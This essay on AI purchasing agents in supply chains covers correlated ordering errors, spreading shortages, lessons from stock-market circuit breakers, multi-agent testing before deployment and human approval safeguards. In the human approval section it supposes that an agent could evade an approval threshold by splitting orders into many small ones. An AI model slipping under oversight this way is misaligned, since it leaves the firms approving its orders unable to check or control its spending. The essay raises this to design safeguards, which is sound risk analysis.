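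Agents that act alike can also be useful. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. They then gave every model the same false commentary, claiming that the asset was worth 25–30% less than its displayed value. When only language models traded, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in the market of random traders. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so part of the error came from the models following instructions. For purchasing agents, the equivalent danger would be a false report of a shortage that every buyer read at the same time.

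### Faster orders and spreading shortages

According to *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026), software can cut the time it takes to notice and respond to a problem from days to minutes. The goods may still take weeks to arrive.

The shop in an earlier example ignored its pipeline, so it ordered the same 8 missing cases in each of the four weeks before the first delivery came. If it ordered them every day instead, it would place 28 orders, or 224 cases in all. A shop that counted its pipeline would order the 8 cases once, however often it made decisions. Ordering more often is therefore dangerous mainly for a buyer that neglects its pipeline, as untrained language models tend to. Supervisors would also have less time to step in, since a weekly review could come after seven bad orders instead of one.

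Faster paperwork has a clear benefit too, because it shortens the lead time and so reduces the amplification at each tier.

A shortage can also reach firms that had no dealings with the supplier that failed. Suppose suppliers A and B can each make 60 units a week, and each has five customers that need 10 units apiece. A shuts down, and its customers turn to B. B now has orders for 100 units and can fill only 60% of each order, so its original customers are each 4 units short. If they inflate their orders or turn to a third supplier, the shortage spreads further.

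Human buyers also switch suppliers, but agents could do it before the new supplier had decided which customers to serve first. Gieger and Metzger warn that firms with similar data and software could all increase demand for the same suppliers or transport. They give no evidence, but Metzger works for SAP, which sells supply-chain software, and so has little reason to exaggerate the danger.

### The case for automated buyers

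A fair assessment must compare these risks with those of human buyers, who already cause large order swings and start runs on scarce goods. There is a serious case for replacing human buyers with agents.

A firm can make an agent follow a formula by having ordinary code calculate the order. It is harder to get people to follow a rule. The beer-game players didn't reliably follow the best rule even though they had just heard it.

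Agents also seem less likely than people to place panic orders, judging by Alibaba's experience during the lockdowns and most of the beer-game results, though telling them to be cautious can undo this advantage.

When agents do make mistakes, retraining can help, as it did for the chain of Long and colleagues. A vendor could send such a correction to thousands of buyers in one update, whereas teaching thousands of people would take years. (A faulty update would spread just as fast.)

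The best chain of untrained agents already had lower costs than the typical student team, and newer models should do better. A firm can also store everything an agent read before placing an order, then rerun the decision with one fact changed. This would help investigators find the cause of an order swing.

I find this case convincing for one firm that replaces an erratic buyer with a well-tested agent. It is much weaker for a whole market, because nearly all the favourable results come from single firms or from chains without rival buyers. The retraining that worked used experience from all four tiers, and competitors may be unwilling to train together.

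### What stock-market circuit breakers can teach

Automated agents have long reacted to one another in stock markets. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues cite later research which found that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

A very short pause in trading seems to have helped. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how an automatic safeguard at the exchange operator CME stopped trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buying interest increased and prices began to recover, even though the program behind the largest sale kept selling for several more minutes.

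That June, the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a trial of trading pauses for individual stocks, and in 2012 it approved a revised system, according to its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. Under the rules in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, trading across the market halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day, unless the fall happens near the end of the day. A fall of 20% halts trading until the next day.

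A stock market trading halt would be hard to copy in supply chains. Firms place orders privately with thousands of suppliers, so no exchange could stop them all. A jump in orders is also harder to interpret than a sharp fall in a share index. It may reflect a real need, in which case blocking the orders could cause a shortage.

A halt in ordering would also do more harm than a halt in stock trading, because most investors can wait 15 minutes, but shops keep selling while they can't order. If 20 shops that each order 10 cases a day couldn't order for five days, their supplier would get no orders for those five days and then orders for 1,200 cases on the sixth, instead of the usual 200. An outage at an AI company whose model placed the orders could have the same effect. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists reliance on a few cloud and model providers among the systemic risks of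 AI agents.

Mistakes in a supply chain also last longer, because a factory that has made 1,000 unwanted cases still has to store or sell them. But orders often take days or weeks to ship, so people have time to question or cancel them. A supplier could hold an unusually large order until the customer confirms it, as an exchange pauses trading in a single stock.

Even in finance, officials doubt that existing safeguards will be enough for AI agents. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members discuss how agents could shorten decision times in ways that challenge kill switches. Breeden (2026) explains in *Agents of change* that the Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate herding among agents. Breeden also raises the possibility of a switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market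 if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

### A test before deployment

Testing one agent at a time would miss most of these problems. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) asks whether a group of agents can exceed an institution's risk limits while each looks acceptable alone. This could happen with the 100 buyers above, since an extra 10 units would hardly stand out in any one firm's accounts.

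A more useful test would simulate the whole chain, with several buyers competing for each supplier's goods. For example, it could have ten buyers and two suppliers, run for 50 weeks, and combine these conditions:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| The other buyers | Copies of the same model; different models; formulas fitted to human players; a group that includes one buyer programmed to inflate its orders |
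| Supply | Normal; 60% of normal for eight weeks |
| Demand | Steady; a lasting doubling; steady, with a false report of a shortage |

That makes 24 combinations. Each needs about 300 runs to give a 95% chance of seeing a type of failure that occurs in 1% of runs. The whole test would involve at most 4.3 million ordering decisions, close to the number of model calls Zhang and colleagues made in one part of their study.

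Testing with a lasting rise in demand is essential, because an agent that orders too cautiously or a tight order cap looks excellent when demand never rises for long. Mixing models also matters, because a firm can't choose its rivals' software. Chopra and colleagues designed their protocol for agents that separate organizations would build and own, but they tested it with every agent running on the same model.

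The report on such a test should give the average cost, the cost exceeded in one run out of 20, and the cost of the worst run. It should also show stockouts, variance ratios and the costs to suppliers and rival buyers, since an agent can reduce its own costs by shifting them to others. A well-tuned base-stock policy should go through the same test for comparison.

Replaying old purchasing records can't replace simulation, because the records show only how suppliers responded to the orders the firm actually placed. If a new agent would have ordered more, the replay can't show whether suppliers would have run short. But simulated suppliers and rivals may behave differently from real ones. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well such tests match real deployments.

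### Safeguards once agents are ordering

Any firm can track its own variance ratio, but only imprecisely. Over 26 weeks, the standard error of a variance is about 28% of its value even if orders are independent from week to week, so a rise in the ratio from 1.5 to 2 could be chance. After removing seasonal changes and other shared shifts in demand, a supplier can also check whether its customers' orders move together. If 100 customers' orders each have a standard deviation of 5 and their total has a standard deviation of 228, the average correlation between them is about 0.2.

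A firm can stage its roll-out by starting with a few randomly chosen products, as Amazon did in its trial, while keeping the old method for the rest. Hammond and colleagues also recommend introducing model updates gradually, which a vendor could do by updating its customers at different times. But a small trial can't reveal how much shared errors will matter later. If 5 of the 100 buyers in the earlier example make identical errors and the other 95 make independent ones, the standard deviation of the total is 55, barely above the 50 for fully independent buyers. If 50 buyers make identical errors instead, it is 252. A market could therefore look safe early in adoption and become unstable as more firms bought the same software.

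**Human approval.** Gieger and Metzger advise firms to decide which orders need approval before a disruption starts. Breeden considers it unrealistic for a person to check everything an agent does, so the buying firm has to set a threshold. The threshold should apply to the total ordered over a full lead time, because an agent could otherwise stay below it by placing many small orders. The approver needs to see which orders have been placed but not yet delivered. Approval won't catch the excess when 100 firms each order 10 units too many. Approvers can also cause problems, as the staff of the Chinese supermarket chain did when they changed the software's recommendations.

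A supplier can make inflated orders pointless by dividing scarce goods according to what each customer sold before the shortage. In the earlier example of two buyers competing for 100 units, each would get 50 if their past sales were equal, however much they ordered. A supplier can adopt this rule without anyone else's agreement, and it works whether a person or a program places the order. However, it treats new and fast-growing customers unfairly. It also needs honest sales figures, because allocating by past purchases instead would reward over-buying before a shortage.

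### Responsibility across firms

No current rule appears to require a firm to test its purchasing agent together with those of other firms. Finance comes closest to having a supervisor for the whole system. The Bank of England has simulated how financial firms react as they learn of one another's actions, and its Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). Shops and manufacturers have no equivalent supervisor for their ordering.

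Existing law also fits the problem poorly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that agents with similar models and training data may settle on similar strategies without any cooperation between their owners. It calls correlated behaviour among people, by contrast, "always intentional", which is too strong, because the supermarket's stores rushed to order from the same warehouse without any agreement. But a law against agreements between competitors would do little about such a rush, whether people or agents placed the orders.

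A software vendor with many customers is best placed to test for shared errors because it knows which customers use the same model and similar instructions. A large manufacturer could require such a test before buying the software. If rival firms wanted to test their agents together, an independent laboratory could run copies of the agents and publish only the combined results, so that no firm learned another's purchasing plans.

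It would still be hard to decide who should pay for a glut. If 100 buyers each order 10 units too many and later cancel them, the supplier has 1,000 unwanted units, but no single buyer has done much harm. Hammond and colleagues treat liability for harm that no single AI system caused as an unsolved problem. Suppliers can protect themselves with cancellation charges or take-or-pay contracts, though those with little bargaining power may have to accept the risk.
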